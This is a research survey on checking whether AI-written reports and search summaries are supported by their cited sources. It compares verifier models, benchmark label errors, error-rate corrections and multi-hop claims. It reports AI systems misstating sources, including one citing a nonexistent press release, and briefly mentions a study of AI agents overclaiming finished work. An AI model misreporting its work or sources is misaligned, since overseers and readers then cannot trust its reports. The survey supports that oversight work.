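| GPT-5.4-mini | 624 citations in one report | 14% | 18% |
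| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 495 claims from eleven datasets | 14% | 27% |
| Jev | 495 claims from eleven datasets | 23% | 18% |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. Within each test, the verifiers that accept fewer unsupported claims reject more supported ones.

Some verifiers return a score instead of a yes or no, so their strictness can be judged separately from their ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. Goo and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen supported claim scored higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. It did so 87% to 90% of the time for GPT-4o, DeBERTa-NLI and AttrScore-3B, with overlapping intervals. The three therefore distinguish claims about equally well and differ mainly in the score above which a claim counts as supported, a threshold that an overseer can adjust.

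Verifiers that differ in how strictly they judge support also flag different claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool against the comments behind them. MiniCheck, a small trained checker, flagged 28.8% as unsupported and a general language model flagged 11.0%, but they agreed on only 8.7%. Both found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance. One verifier's estimate of how often a system misstates its sources is therefore hard to interpret, but it can still help show which topics are worst.

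### Mistakes in the answer key

A benchmark can also mark a verifier's correct answer as wrong if the human label is mistaken. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and looked for errors in the human labels. They ran four models on every claim and selected the cases where a model disagreed with the label. Three further checks by language models removed the cases where the disagreeing model had argued badly, leaving 344 for people to inspect.

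The model was wrong in only 68 of the 344 cases. The label was wrong in 117, and the claim was ambiguous in 159. Of all the claims, 6.7% had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a news article calls a football club "United" and the claim calls it the "Red Devils". A reader who knows that this is Manchester United's nickname would accept the claim, but one who doesn't might reject it.

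Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised the scores and changed the ranking. The macro-F1 of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 73 to 85. MiniCheck's score rose less, and it fell from second place to fifth among nine verifiers. The corrected scores are probably a little too high, because Seo and colleagues rechecked a label only if at least one of four models had given a different one. A wrong label that matched all four models' answers would have stayed in the data.

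*AtomCite* (2026) found a similar effect in citations to individual pages of long documents. Measured against automatic labels, a verifier that read only the extracted text scored higher than one that saw an image of the page. Two people then judged the disputed cases without seeing the labels or the verdicts, and their judgments showed that the advantage came from errors in the labels.

Bad labels may explain why scores on LLM-AggreFact have moved so little. The clearest case is ExpertQA, the part with questions and answers from specialist fields. The top systems of November 2026 all score between 59% and 61% on it, not far above guessing. Li and colleagues got about the same score from GPT-4 in 2024, though on a different sample and using macro-F1. It seems unlikely that models made no progress on these claims in more than two years. When Seo and colleagues cleaned their ExpertQA sample,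 the number of unsupported claims fell from 50 to 29.

Li and colleagues had already found one cause in their AttributionBench study. They examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5 and attributed about 27% to the annotators having read the whole web page while the model received only an extract. Two thirds were the model's own mistakes, mostly overlooked details or a failure to draw a simple inference. Even after training for the task, GPT-3.5 reached only about 80% macro-F1. That score is now mainly of historical interest, but the mismatch in evidence can affect any test that gives the verifier less text than the annotators had.

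### Small checkers trained for the job

A small model trained only to compare claims with documents can run on an ordinary computer, which matters when the documents are confidential. MiniCheck is one such model, with seven billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14,000 examples from an existing dataset and 21,000 that a much larger model generated. It scores 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, slightly more than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored without examples in the prompt, and only two points below the best systems of late 2026.

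MiniCheck does less well when a claim requires several steps of reasoning. On the corrected data from CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats, Seo and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 59 for MiniCheck and 75 for o1, which had nine worked examples in its prompt. Extra training can narrow such gaps. When they added 25,000 synthetic multi-step examples to a different small model's training data, its CoverBench score rose from 58.5 to 66.0.

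Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained an even smaller model, with one billion parameters, to write a short chain of reasoning before its verdict. It scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, while a version trained to give the verdict alone scored 57.5%. ThinknCheck's advantage over MiniCheck is small, and it was trained on the development portion of LLM-AggreFact, so its training included claims of the same kind as those in the test.

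ThinknCheck's larger lead on scientific claims is somewhat doubtful. On SciFact, a dataset of claims about research abstracts, it scored 64.7% and MiniCheck scored exactly 50%, which a verifier would get by always giving the same answer. But Seo and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of about 90 for MiniCheck on a cleaned sample of SciFact. A gap that large suggests that one of the teams had a problem running the model. The same difficulty arose when do Rosario and Atef tested another version of MiniCheck, which scored far below everything else. They left it out because they couldn't tell whether the model or their installation was at fault. Anyone who installs a small checker should try to reproduce a published score before relying on it.

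None of these small models checks arithmetic reliably. When Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into claims, half of them false, ThinknCheck judged 52% correctly and MiniCheck 51%. A variant with extra training on science and arithmetic reached 61%. If a report says that spending doubled and the source gives only the two amounts, a small model's verdict is unreliable.

### Spending more computation on a claim

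Better evidence doesn't remove all errors. In one setting of *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a verifier chose passages from a small, well-stocked collection. It made 62 errors, and in 56 of those cases it had the complete evidence. To reduce such errors, an overseer can use a larger model, ask the same model several times, or divide the work among several roles.

Pavlíček and colleagues compared all of these on 300 real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. For each claim, every model received the same passages, usually eight, which mixed the evidence that the dataset's annotators had recorded with passages about other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence.

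| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, one reading | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, one reading | 156 |
| Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, one reading | 157 |
| 9B model, majority vote of five readings | 196 |
| Multi-role procedure alone | 153 to 164 |
| 9B model, with its verdict replaced when the multi-role procedure reached one | 195 |

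Qwen 27B did worse than Qwen 9B mainly because it answered "not enough information" more often, on 151 claims compared with 93. When it did decide, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the 9B model. For example, one claim named two men who threw bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The passage described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim and called the missing names a minor gap, while the 27B model and Gemma answered "not enough information". The annotators had labelled the claim as supported, so those two answers counted as errors.

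An overseer who wants to keep unsupported claims out of a report might well prefer the 27B model. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the real evidence and left only the unrelated passages, the 9B model still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims and the 27B model on 21. The comparison may also be unfair to the larger model, because the researchers developed the prompt with the 9B model, compressed all the models to fit on one machine, and switched off their reasoning. The study shows that a larger model isn't automatically a more accurate verifier, but it doesn't rule out that size helps in general.

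In the multi-role procedure, one call to a model looks for the strongest case for the claim that the evidence allows, and another looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Both must quote the passages they rely on, and software checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without being told what it is supposed to show. Finally, software derives a verdict, or abstains if no finding survives.

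Used alone, the hearing abstained on almost half the claims, and some of those abstentions were plainly mistakes. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the packet contained three estimates of about 8% to 11%, and three of the models refuted the claim in a single reading. Every version of the hearing abstained because a rule required the claim to state the period of the comparison. The hearing was more useful as a second opinion. Replacing the 9B model's verdict with the hearing's, whenever the hearing reached one, corrected 16 errors and introduced 7.

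The hearing gained a net nine claims but required almost six times as much text processing as a single reading. The vote of five gained ten claims with slightly less processing than the hearing. The hearing leaves a record of quotations that a person can inspect, though nobody has yet tested whether such a record helps. The choice of auditor model mattered far more than the choice of models to propose the findings, so the auditor is the one to choose carefully.

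Using a panel of different models also helps less than one might hope. Hobbs and Hinson's system counts evidence against a claim only if two of its three models agree. It beat the two cheaper models by about two points, but on a sample of 2,992 claims it scored 80.0%, statistically level with the 79.6% of the frontier model alone. Adding weaker models can even lower a panel's score. In *SciTrue*, a weighted combination of the three strongest models scored 72.2% on pairs of claims, while a combination of all eight scored 66.2%. Panels help most when their members make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones, as a later section explains.

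Adding worked examples to the prompt is an easier way to improve performance. Seo and colleagues wrote nine, three for each verdict, and almost every model they tried did better. o1's macro-F1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in their study. The models they tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and examples may help newer ones less, but writing nine takes only an afternoon.

### Asking the same question again

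A verifier that gives different verdicts when rerun on the same input is hard to rely on, even if its average accuracy is good. Strong models are now fairly stable when the input is identical. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents eight times each to determine whether the agents had admitted leaving work unfinished. All eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority about 98% of the time. This task resembles citation checking in that the model compares a statement with a record.

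Verdicts vary more when the input changes slightly. Pavlíček and colleagues had a 9B model judge each claim five times, changing only the order of the passages, and its five verdicts agreed on just 200 of the 300 claims. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the reordering and how much to the weaker model.

Repeating a check is most useful for finding claims that a person should review. If the verdict changes when the passages are reordered, the case is probably close. A stable verdict is weaker evidence, since a model that misreads a sentence may misread it the same way every time. In an earlier trial by Pavlíček and colleagues with 100 claims, a vote over eight verdicts was right on 48 claims, and a single verdict was right on 50.

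### Choosing a verifier

Price doesn't predict accuracy well in these results, so there is little reason to pay for the most expensive model by default. An overseer also can't tell from a benchmark average how a model will perform on a particular kind of report. A better method is to label a few hundred claims from similar reports by hand, run two or three candidate models on them, and compare their false-pass and false-rejection rates. Two people should label the difficult claims, because published answer keys are often wrong. For claims that involve calculation, tables or long arguments, the candidates should include a strong general model with its reasoning switched on.

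If the verifier returns a score, the overseer can also use the labelled claims to choose a cutoff for flagging claims. Goo and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, which needs only the claims known to be unsupported. Suppose there are 99 of these, and the overseer wants to catch at least 90% of future unsupported claims. The overseer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest, takes the 90th as the cutoff, and flags every new claim that scores at or below it. A new unsupported claim's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions relative to those 99 scores, so the claim has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

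For *n* labelled claims and a tolerated miss rate *α*, the cut-off is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the verifier is poor, but a poor verifier will also flag many supported claims. The guarantee assumes that new unsupported claims are like the old ones. If the overseer sets the cut-off using crude errors, such as links to the wrong page, and the next report contains subtle overstatements, the verifier may miss more than 10% of them.

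## How often AI-written reports misstate their sources, and what a passed check is worth

With a verifier, researchers can check thousands of citations and estimate how often AI-written text misstates its sources. Their estimates range from about one claim in ten to more than half. Some of that range reflects real differences between the texts, but much of it comes from how each team counted support and how often its verifier was wrong.

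### Reports by deep research agents

Deep research agents are AI systems that search many web pages and write long reports with citations. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 language models in this role on 130 research questions. For each citation, they checked whether the link opened, the page was on topic, and the page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. A sentence failed the last check if the page contradicted it, didn't mention its facts, or left them uncertain.

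For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links opened and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences that cited them. Seven of the eleven show the pattern:

| Model | Links that opened | Relevant pages | Supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
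| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models didn't reliably do better, since Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. Newer versions have superseded all of these models. The three open-weight models mostly failed at an earlier stage: they produced a report with usable citations in only 17% to 40% of attempts.

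Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because each model probably answered 30 questions, or some multiple of 30, rather than the full 130. The published success rates are all multiples of 1/30, such as 83.3% (25/30) and 96.7% (29/30), which 130 questions can't produce.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. With at most two calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's sentences and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. These figures fell to 46% and 74% with ten calls, and to 17% and 58% with 150. At every setting, over 92% of links opened and over 92% of pages were relevant, so the models kept finding suitable pages but reported them less accurately. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many passages.

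The way they counted may also explain part of the fall. Their method checks a sentence against each of its sources separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail both checks even if the pages together support it. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more such sentences. The samples may also be small. Onweller and colleagues give no counts for this experiment, but the percentages for Opus at ten calls exactly match 36 and 29 out of 39.

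In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial agents to write share reports on the same companies as professional analysts at two financial firms, and checked each claim against the page linked to it. With one firm's report format, the pages supported 86% of claims by OpenAI's agent, 76% by Perplexity's, 70% by Gemini's and 53% by Grok's. Between 3% and 13% of claims could not be checked because their links were too general, too changeable or inaccessible. For every agent, claims about numbers failed more often than descriptions. The agents ran on models from 2025.

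Haque and colleagues used the analysts' reports as a human baseline and conclude that the agents fell short on quality of analysis, forecasting and verifiability. They had GPT-5 grade the analysis on a four-point scale, and one firm's analysts scored 2.84 while the best agent scored 2.31.

Some of the failed claims were false and others were true. One report stated that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the cited page gave the date as 3 November. Another report correctly put the number of Amazon shares at about 10.6 billion, but the cited article didn't include that figure. A third correctly valued a takeover at $35 billion but cited a press release that never existed.

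### Google's AI Overviews and medical answers

Far more people read Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries above its search results, than read deep research reports. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned the fact for 7.0% of claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4%. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

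The true rate of unsupported claims could be lower, because Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from social media, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The figures on weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers fetched them. Only 48% of claims passed in the climate category, which consisted largely of forecasts.

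Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found a much worse result for health questions in *Does the Citation Matter?*. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations compiled by OpenAI. The cited pages supported only 47% of the statements they could check. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Of all statements, 21% were factual but had no citation.

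Yet Xu and colleagues had found support for 95% of claims in their health category, the highest of any topic. Google's overviews may have changed between April and September, but the methods differ enough to explain much of the gap. HealthBench questions are long and often complicated, while trending searches are mostly short. Xu and colleagues also accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues considered only the pages cited for that claim. Agnoli and colleagues also used HallOumi, a small classifier that proved stricter than people.

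| Study | Text | Evidence that could support a claim | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports by eleven commercial models | Each cited page by itself | 39–77% |
| Haque and colleagues | Financial reports by four agents | The page linked to the claim | 53–86% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews for trending searches | Any page cited in the overview | 89% |
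| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews for health questions | Pages attached to the statement | 47% |

Another widely quoted range, 50% to 90% "not fully supported", comes from SourceCheckup, a study of how well medical answers match their sources. Papers that quote it differ on what it counts. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) applies it to citations. Xu and colleagues give the same range for individual statements, apparently from the same study. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a journal article on health misinformation, describes the result in terms of fully supported answers.

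The difference matters because one unsupported claim keeps an answer from being fully supported. In the data from Xu and colleagues, 89% of claims were supported, but only 42% of overviews had support for every claim. If the SourceCheckup range refers to whole answers, most individual statements could still be supported.

### Correcting a rate for the verifier's errors

Even with the same text and the same definition of support, a measured rate depends on the verifier. The effect is easy to calculate if its error rates are known. Let *s* be the share of claims that the sources really support, *r* the false-rejection rate and *f* the false-pass rate. The verifier passes a fraction 1 − *r* of the supported claims and a fraction *f* of the unsupported ones, so the share it passes overall is

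*p* = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

Solving for *s* gives the corrected share:

*s* = (*p* − *f*)/(1 − *r* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Agnoli and colleagues applied it to HallOumi. Human coders judged 100 statements and found 67 supported. HallOumi had rejected 16 of those 67, so *r* was 23.9%, and had accepted 3 of the other 33, so *f* was 9.1%. The corrected share is (0.471 − 0.091)/(1 − 0.239 − 0.091), or 56.7%, almost ten points above the raw 47.1%.

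Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their verifier's judgements by hand but published no error rates, so their figures can't be corrected in the same way. But Leung and colleagues used the same checking pipeline when they tested eight models, so their results give some idea of how large the correction could be.

The false-pass rates given earlier for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B follow from the two models' F1 scores and false-rejection rates. Of the 624 claims, 18.4% were supported, which is about 115, leaving 509 unsupported. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18.3% of the supported claims, or 21, and accepted the other 94. In terms of counts, F1 equals twice the number of correctly accepted claims, divided by that same number plus all the errors. If *x* is the number of unsupported claims the model accepted, then

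0.671 = 188/(188 + 21 + *x*)

This gives *x* ≈ 71 out of 509, a false-pass rate of about 14%. For GPT-OSS-120B, with an F1 of 0.649 and a false-rejection rate of 47%, the same calculation gives 12 out of 509, or about 2%. As a check, these counts reproduce the published kappas of 0.58 and 0.59.

Suppose a verifier passes 54% of the claims in a report, roughly the result for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table of models. If the verifier was GPT-5.4-mini, the formula gives a supported share of about 59%. If it was GPT-OSS-120B, the formula gives an impossible 102%, because GPT-OSS rejects so many supported claims that it would pass only 53% of the claims in a report whose claims were all supported. The same 54% could therefore mean that about two fifths of the claims are unsupported or that almost none are.

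Verifier errors are less likely to explain the fall with more searching. Constant error rates make a change look smaller than it is. With GPT-5.4-mini's error rates, a measured fall from 79% to 17% would correspond to a true fall from 95% to 4%. The verifier could have created the fall only if it became stricter as the searches got longer, perhaps because the sentences became more complex.

These corrected values are only rough estimates, because error rates from one test may not apply to other texts. Leung and colleagues used planted errors, so a verifier may have a higher false-pass rate on ordinary reports. Its false-rejection rate could also differ, because so few of the test claims were supported.

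Results from Goo and colleagues show that a checker's error rates can differ greatly between sets of claims. In their human-labelled test, the small classifier DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of the supported claims and accepted 3% of the unsupported ones, but it rejected only 14% to 18% of all citations by AI research assistants. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an impossible supported share of more than 350%. The classifier must have wrongly rejected a much smaller share of the assistants' supported claims, probably because those claims followed the wording of their sources more closely.

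### What a pass or a rejection is worth

An overseer usually wants to know how likely it is that the source supports a claim the verifier has accepted. That likelihood depends on the verifier's error rates and on how many of the report's claims are unsupported. The table applies the error rates from Leung and colleagues' test to three imaginary reports of 100 claims each.

| Unsupported claims in the report | Verifier | Claims passed | Unsupported claims among them | Claims rejected | Supported claims among them |
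|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | GPT-5.4-mini | 41 | 8.3 | 59 | 7.3 |
| 60 | GPT-OSS-120B | 23 | 1.4 | 77 | 18.8 |
| 25 | GPT-5.4-mini | 65 | 3.5 | 35 | 13.7 |
| 25 | GPT-OSS-120B | 40 | 0.6 | 60 | 35.3 |
| 2 | GPT-5.4-mini | 80 | 0.3 | 20 | 17.9 |
| 2 | GPT-OSS-120B | 52 | less than 0.1 | 48 | 46.1 |

If 25 of 100 claims are unsupported, GPT-5.4-mini passes about 65 claims, of which three or four are unsupported. An overseer who keeps only the claims that pass reduces the unsupported share from 25% to about 5%. GPT-OSS would reject about three more unsupported claims, but also about 22 more supported ones.

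When only two of the report's 100 claims are unsupported, false alarms far outnumber real errors. GPT-5.4-mini rejects about 20 claims, 18 of which are supported. GPT-OSS rejects nearly half the claims to catch the same two errors. The verifiers are as accurate as before, but they now have 98 supported claims to reject by mistake. As writer models improve, an overseer should therefore expect a growing share of a verifier's warnings to be wrong.

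Each verdict changes the odds that a claim is unsupported, meaning the number of unsupported claims for each supported one. A pass divides these odds by (1 − *r*)/*f*, which is about 6 for GPT-5.4-mini and about 23 for GPT-OSS. A rejection multiplies them by (1 − *f*)/*r*, which is 4.7 for GPT-5.4-mini and only 2.1 for GPT-OSS. So a pass from GPT-OSS, the stricter model, is strong evidence that a claim is supported, but a rejection from it is only weak evidence that the claim is unsupported.

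The risk of missing an unsupported claim also adds up over a long report. If 6 of 300 claims are unsupported and GPT-5.4-mini has an independent 86% chance of catching each one, its chance of catching all six is 0.86⁶, or about 41%. It would also reject about 54 sound claims. GPT-OSS would have an 87% chance of catching all six, but it would reject about 138 sound claims.

Some rejected claims need only a different citation. Goo and colleagues tested whether software could find the right passage among those the writer model had been given. BM25, a simple program that matches words, ranked the correct passage first in 69% of cases, compared with 76% for the best language model and 3% for random choice. BM25 can't distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it in similar words, so the verifier has to check the new passage before anyone changes the citation. On real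 output from research assistants, though, most of the flagged claims had no support in any of the passages.

A passed check is also less useful to a reader who mainly wants to know whether an answer is correct. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the health overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews whose sources supported more of their statements scored no better for accuracy (the correlation was 0.01), and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. One possible reason is that the model wrote its answers largely from what it had learned in training and then looked for pages to cite.

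### Anchoring the estimate on human labels

Because error rates transfer so poorly, people need to label some claims from the same reports the verifier is judging. The precision of the final estimate depends mostly on the number of these labels. Agnoli and colleagues ran HallOumi on 12,175 statements, so the uncorrected share of 47.1% has a narrow 95% interval, from 46.1% to 48.2%. After correction, the interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%. Nearly all the added uncertainty comes from having only 100 human labels. Four times as many labels would roughly halve the interval's width, but running the classifier on more overviews would hardly narrow it.

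Another method avoids the formula by sampling passed and rejected claims separately. Suppose a verifier passes 540 of 1,000 claims and rejects 460. People then read 100 random claims from each group and find that 5 of the passed claims are unsupported and 30 of the rejected claims are supported. The estimated number of supported claims is 540 × 0.95 + 460 × 0.30 = 651, or about 65%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If they had instead read 200 claims chosen at random from the full 1,000, the margin would have been between 6 and 7 points. They would have had to read nearly 400 to reduce it to 5, so in this example the verifier roughly halves the number of claims people need to read.

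Xu and colleagues tested their own verifier by having two people review 20 verdicts of each of five kinds. The reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100, but the 20 verdicts labelled "clear", meaning that a source directly supports the claim, represented almost 83,000 claims, so each stood for more than 4,000. The reviewers changed one of these 20. If that claim was unsupported, the estimated rate of unsupported claims would rise from 11% to about 15%. If its source supported it in looser terms, the estimate wouldn't change. An overseer who uses this method should read more claims from the largest group, even if the verifier seems to do well there.

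Using several verifiers doesn't remove the need for human labels. Goo and colleagues ran three verifiers on 300 cited sentences from research assistants. The verifiers mostly agreed about which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. A majority vote would produce a single list of flags, but without human labels nobody would know whether the majority was right.

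Goo and colleagues also measured what happens when the labelled examples are easier than the claims the verifier will face. Using the conformal method described earlier, they chose a cutoff score that should catch 90% of unsupported citations. The unsupported examples they used to set it paired a claim with an irrelevant passage from the same paper. The verifier caught 90% of new examples of the same kind, as intended. But when the passage was on the right topic and human annotators had judged that it didn't support the claim, the verifier caught only 37%. Raising the target to 98% increased this only to 61%.

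Goo and colleagues recommend choosing the cutoff again, using unsupported citations from the kind of report being checked. This restores the guarantee, but the verifier then flags more claims for people to review. When the cutoff was chosen with the easy examples, the verifier flagged only about 3% to 6% of the assistants' citations, which would understate the amount of review needed to catch subtle errors.

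A small set of labeled examples is still useful if the overseer allows for its size. With 25 unsupported examples, a cutoff set at the score that caught 90% of them caught about 85% of new ones. The conformal method, which sets a slightly more cautious cutoff when examples are few, caught 92%. With about 200 examples, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

An overseer will struggle to find that many unsupported claims when the writer model makes few mistakes. If 2% of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 200 will contain about four, too few to estimate a false-pass rate. The overseer can find more by reading claims that the verifier rejected, but those don't include the errors the verifier missed. Planting errors in real reports provides as many examples as needed, but the planted errors must be as subtle as the mistakes the writer model actually makes.

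## Claims that need several sources at once

Some claims follow only when a reader combines facts from several passages. Researchers call these multi-hop claims, with one hop for each fact the reader has to find. Take the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France", about an invented company, and suppose a report cites three sources for it:

| Source | What it contains |
|---|---|
| A, a company history | The engineer Marie Keller founded Acme in 1958. |
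| B, a biographical dictionary | Marie Keller, engineer, was born in Strasbourg in 1930. |
| C, an atlas | Strasbourg is a city in eastern France. |

A reader with all three sources will accept the claim, but a verifier that reads them one at a time will reject it each time. Source A gives no birthplace, source B doesn't mention Acme, and source C mentions neither Acme nor Keller.

Splitting the claim creates the opposite risk. "Marie Keller founded Acme", "Marie Keller was born in Strasbourg" and "Strasbourg is in France" each have a supporting source. But if source B describes a different engineer called Marie Keller, and Acme's founder was born in Zurich, all three smaller claims pass even though the original claim is false.

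### Judging the cited passages together

The simplest remedy for the false rejections is to give the verifier all the cited passages at once. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for answers with citations, has a recall score that rates each sentence against all its cited documents together, as 1, 0.5 or 0. Its precision score rates the sentence against each document separately and averages the results. The Acme claim would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5 at most, since no source supports more than part of it. The precision score helps expose irrelevant citations, but here it would penalise three citations that the claim needs.

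A better way to find irrelevant citations is to remove one source at a time and judge the claim again. If source B is removed, the remaining sources don't show where Keller was born, so the citation to B is relevant.

Joint checking also needs a rule about missing premises. The instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, allow several passages to support a claim together but forbid the verifier to fill in a missing premise. This rule can matter even when the premise seems obvious, such as that Strasbourg is in France. If Keller had been born there in 1900, the city would have belonged to Germany at the time, and a verifier that relied on its knowledge of the modern map would miss the problem.

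The checker must also work out which citations belong to the claim. According to *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), models mostly put all their citations at the end of a sentence, so a checker should let any of them support any part of it. In the reports examined for *DEER* (2025), 37.5% of the verifiable claims had no citation marker. For example, a report might cite source A when it introduces Keller and source B when it describes her childhood, then later say without a citation that Acme's founder was born in France. DEER's checker gives an uncited claim the citations of the earlier sentences it depends on.

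Older models often failed to combine passages even when given all of them. For *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built 161,174 training and test examples from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links such as "Acme, founded by, Marie Keller". They selected linked facts that answered a question and had ChatGPT write them out as citations. They deleted some of the links to create citations that only partly supported the answer. GPT-4, given a few worked examples, scored a micro-F1 (roughly the share of correct verdicts) of 0.745 when one citation was enough. Its score fell to 0.492 when the answer depended on a chain of facts, each leading to the next, and to 0.473 when the answer had to meet several conditions at once, such as a film with both a certain director and a certain star.

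Models often mistook partial support for full support. One citation listed Heath Ledger among the stars of *10 Things I Hate About You* but not his role as Patrick, which was the fact in question. Small models that Hu and colleagues trained on their data scored 0.82 to 0.85 on chains. But one of them scored only 0.38 overall on 215 hand-labelled items from another dataset. Much of what it had learned was therefore probably specific to the training data.

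A joint check can also fail because the writer model left out a citation. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, which averaged 41 pages, and had them mark the exact passages, tables or figures behind each answer. To identify the essential evidence, the researchers masked one item at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer. Recall is the share of that essential evidence that a model cites.

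Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 68.9% with a single document and 69.4% with several documents of which only one held the evidence. It fell to 55.3% when the evidence was spread over several documents. The quality of its answers fell much less, from 86.7 out of 100 on single-document questions to 82.8 on those with scattered evidence. GPT-5.4's recall, by contrast, dropped from 35.9% to 25.7% when other documents were present, whether or not they held any of the evidence. A model may therefore work out correctly that Acme's founder was born in France and still fail to cite the page with her birthplace. The verifier will then reject a true claim because the evidence it received doesn't support it.

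### When every part is true and the whole is false

Models do make errors like the one with the two Kellers. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models for biographies of people who share a name with others, and supplied Wikipedia passages that might cover several people with the same name. One biography gave Dick Hanley the birth year of a swimmer and the death year of a namesake from American football. Wikipedia supported every fact, so the biography scored 100% on a fact-by-fact check.

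Chiang and Lee propose grouping the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, finding the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checking the whole group against that page alone. When human annotators applied this rule, the scores of two models that often mixed people up fell by 8 to 16 points. Those models date from 2023. Current ones probably confuse namesakes less often, but checking each fact separately would still miss the confusion when it happens. For the Acme claim, the verifier should look for details beyond the name that connect sources A and B, such as Keller's profession and dates.

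Preparing a claim for checking can also hide an error. *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaced "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with the title *War Dogs*. The film came out in a different year, so the replacement removed the wrong year before anyone could check it. A checker can avoid this by adding the title and keeping the description.

Models are also weaker at judging how facts fit together than at judging the facts themselves. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, started with true claims about clinical trials, tables and charts, and had GPT-5-mini turn them into false ones. The most prominent fact in each claim remained correct, but the claim drew a wrong connection between parts of the evidence. People removed the ambiguous cases, which left about 200 claims of each type. For comparison, Liu and colleagues used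 ordinary false claims from existing benchmarks, in which one obvious detail is wrong. The results for clinical trials were:

| Model | Ordinary false claims accepted | False connections accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9% | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.9% | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 13.8% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 26.1% | 13.9% |

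All eight commercial models in the study accepted more false connections than ordinary false claims, on all three types of evidence. The largest gap was on charts, where Gemini 3 Flash accepted 12.7% of the ordinary false claims and 39.4% of the false connections.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the models had overlooked the relevant facts. Listing the facts for them didn't consistently help, but explaining how the facts related to one another did. On trials and tables, the models made few mistakes once the list also included the correct conclusion. A stricter prompt made Gemini 3 Flash reject more false connections, but also more true claims. Telling it to list every part of the claim first made it reject even more under the strict prompt and accept even more under a lenient one. These instructions changed how readily it accepted claims but didn't make it better at telling true ones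 from false ones.

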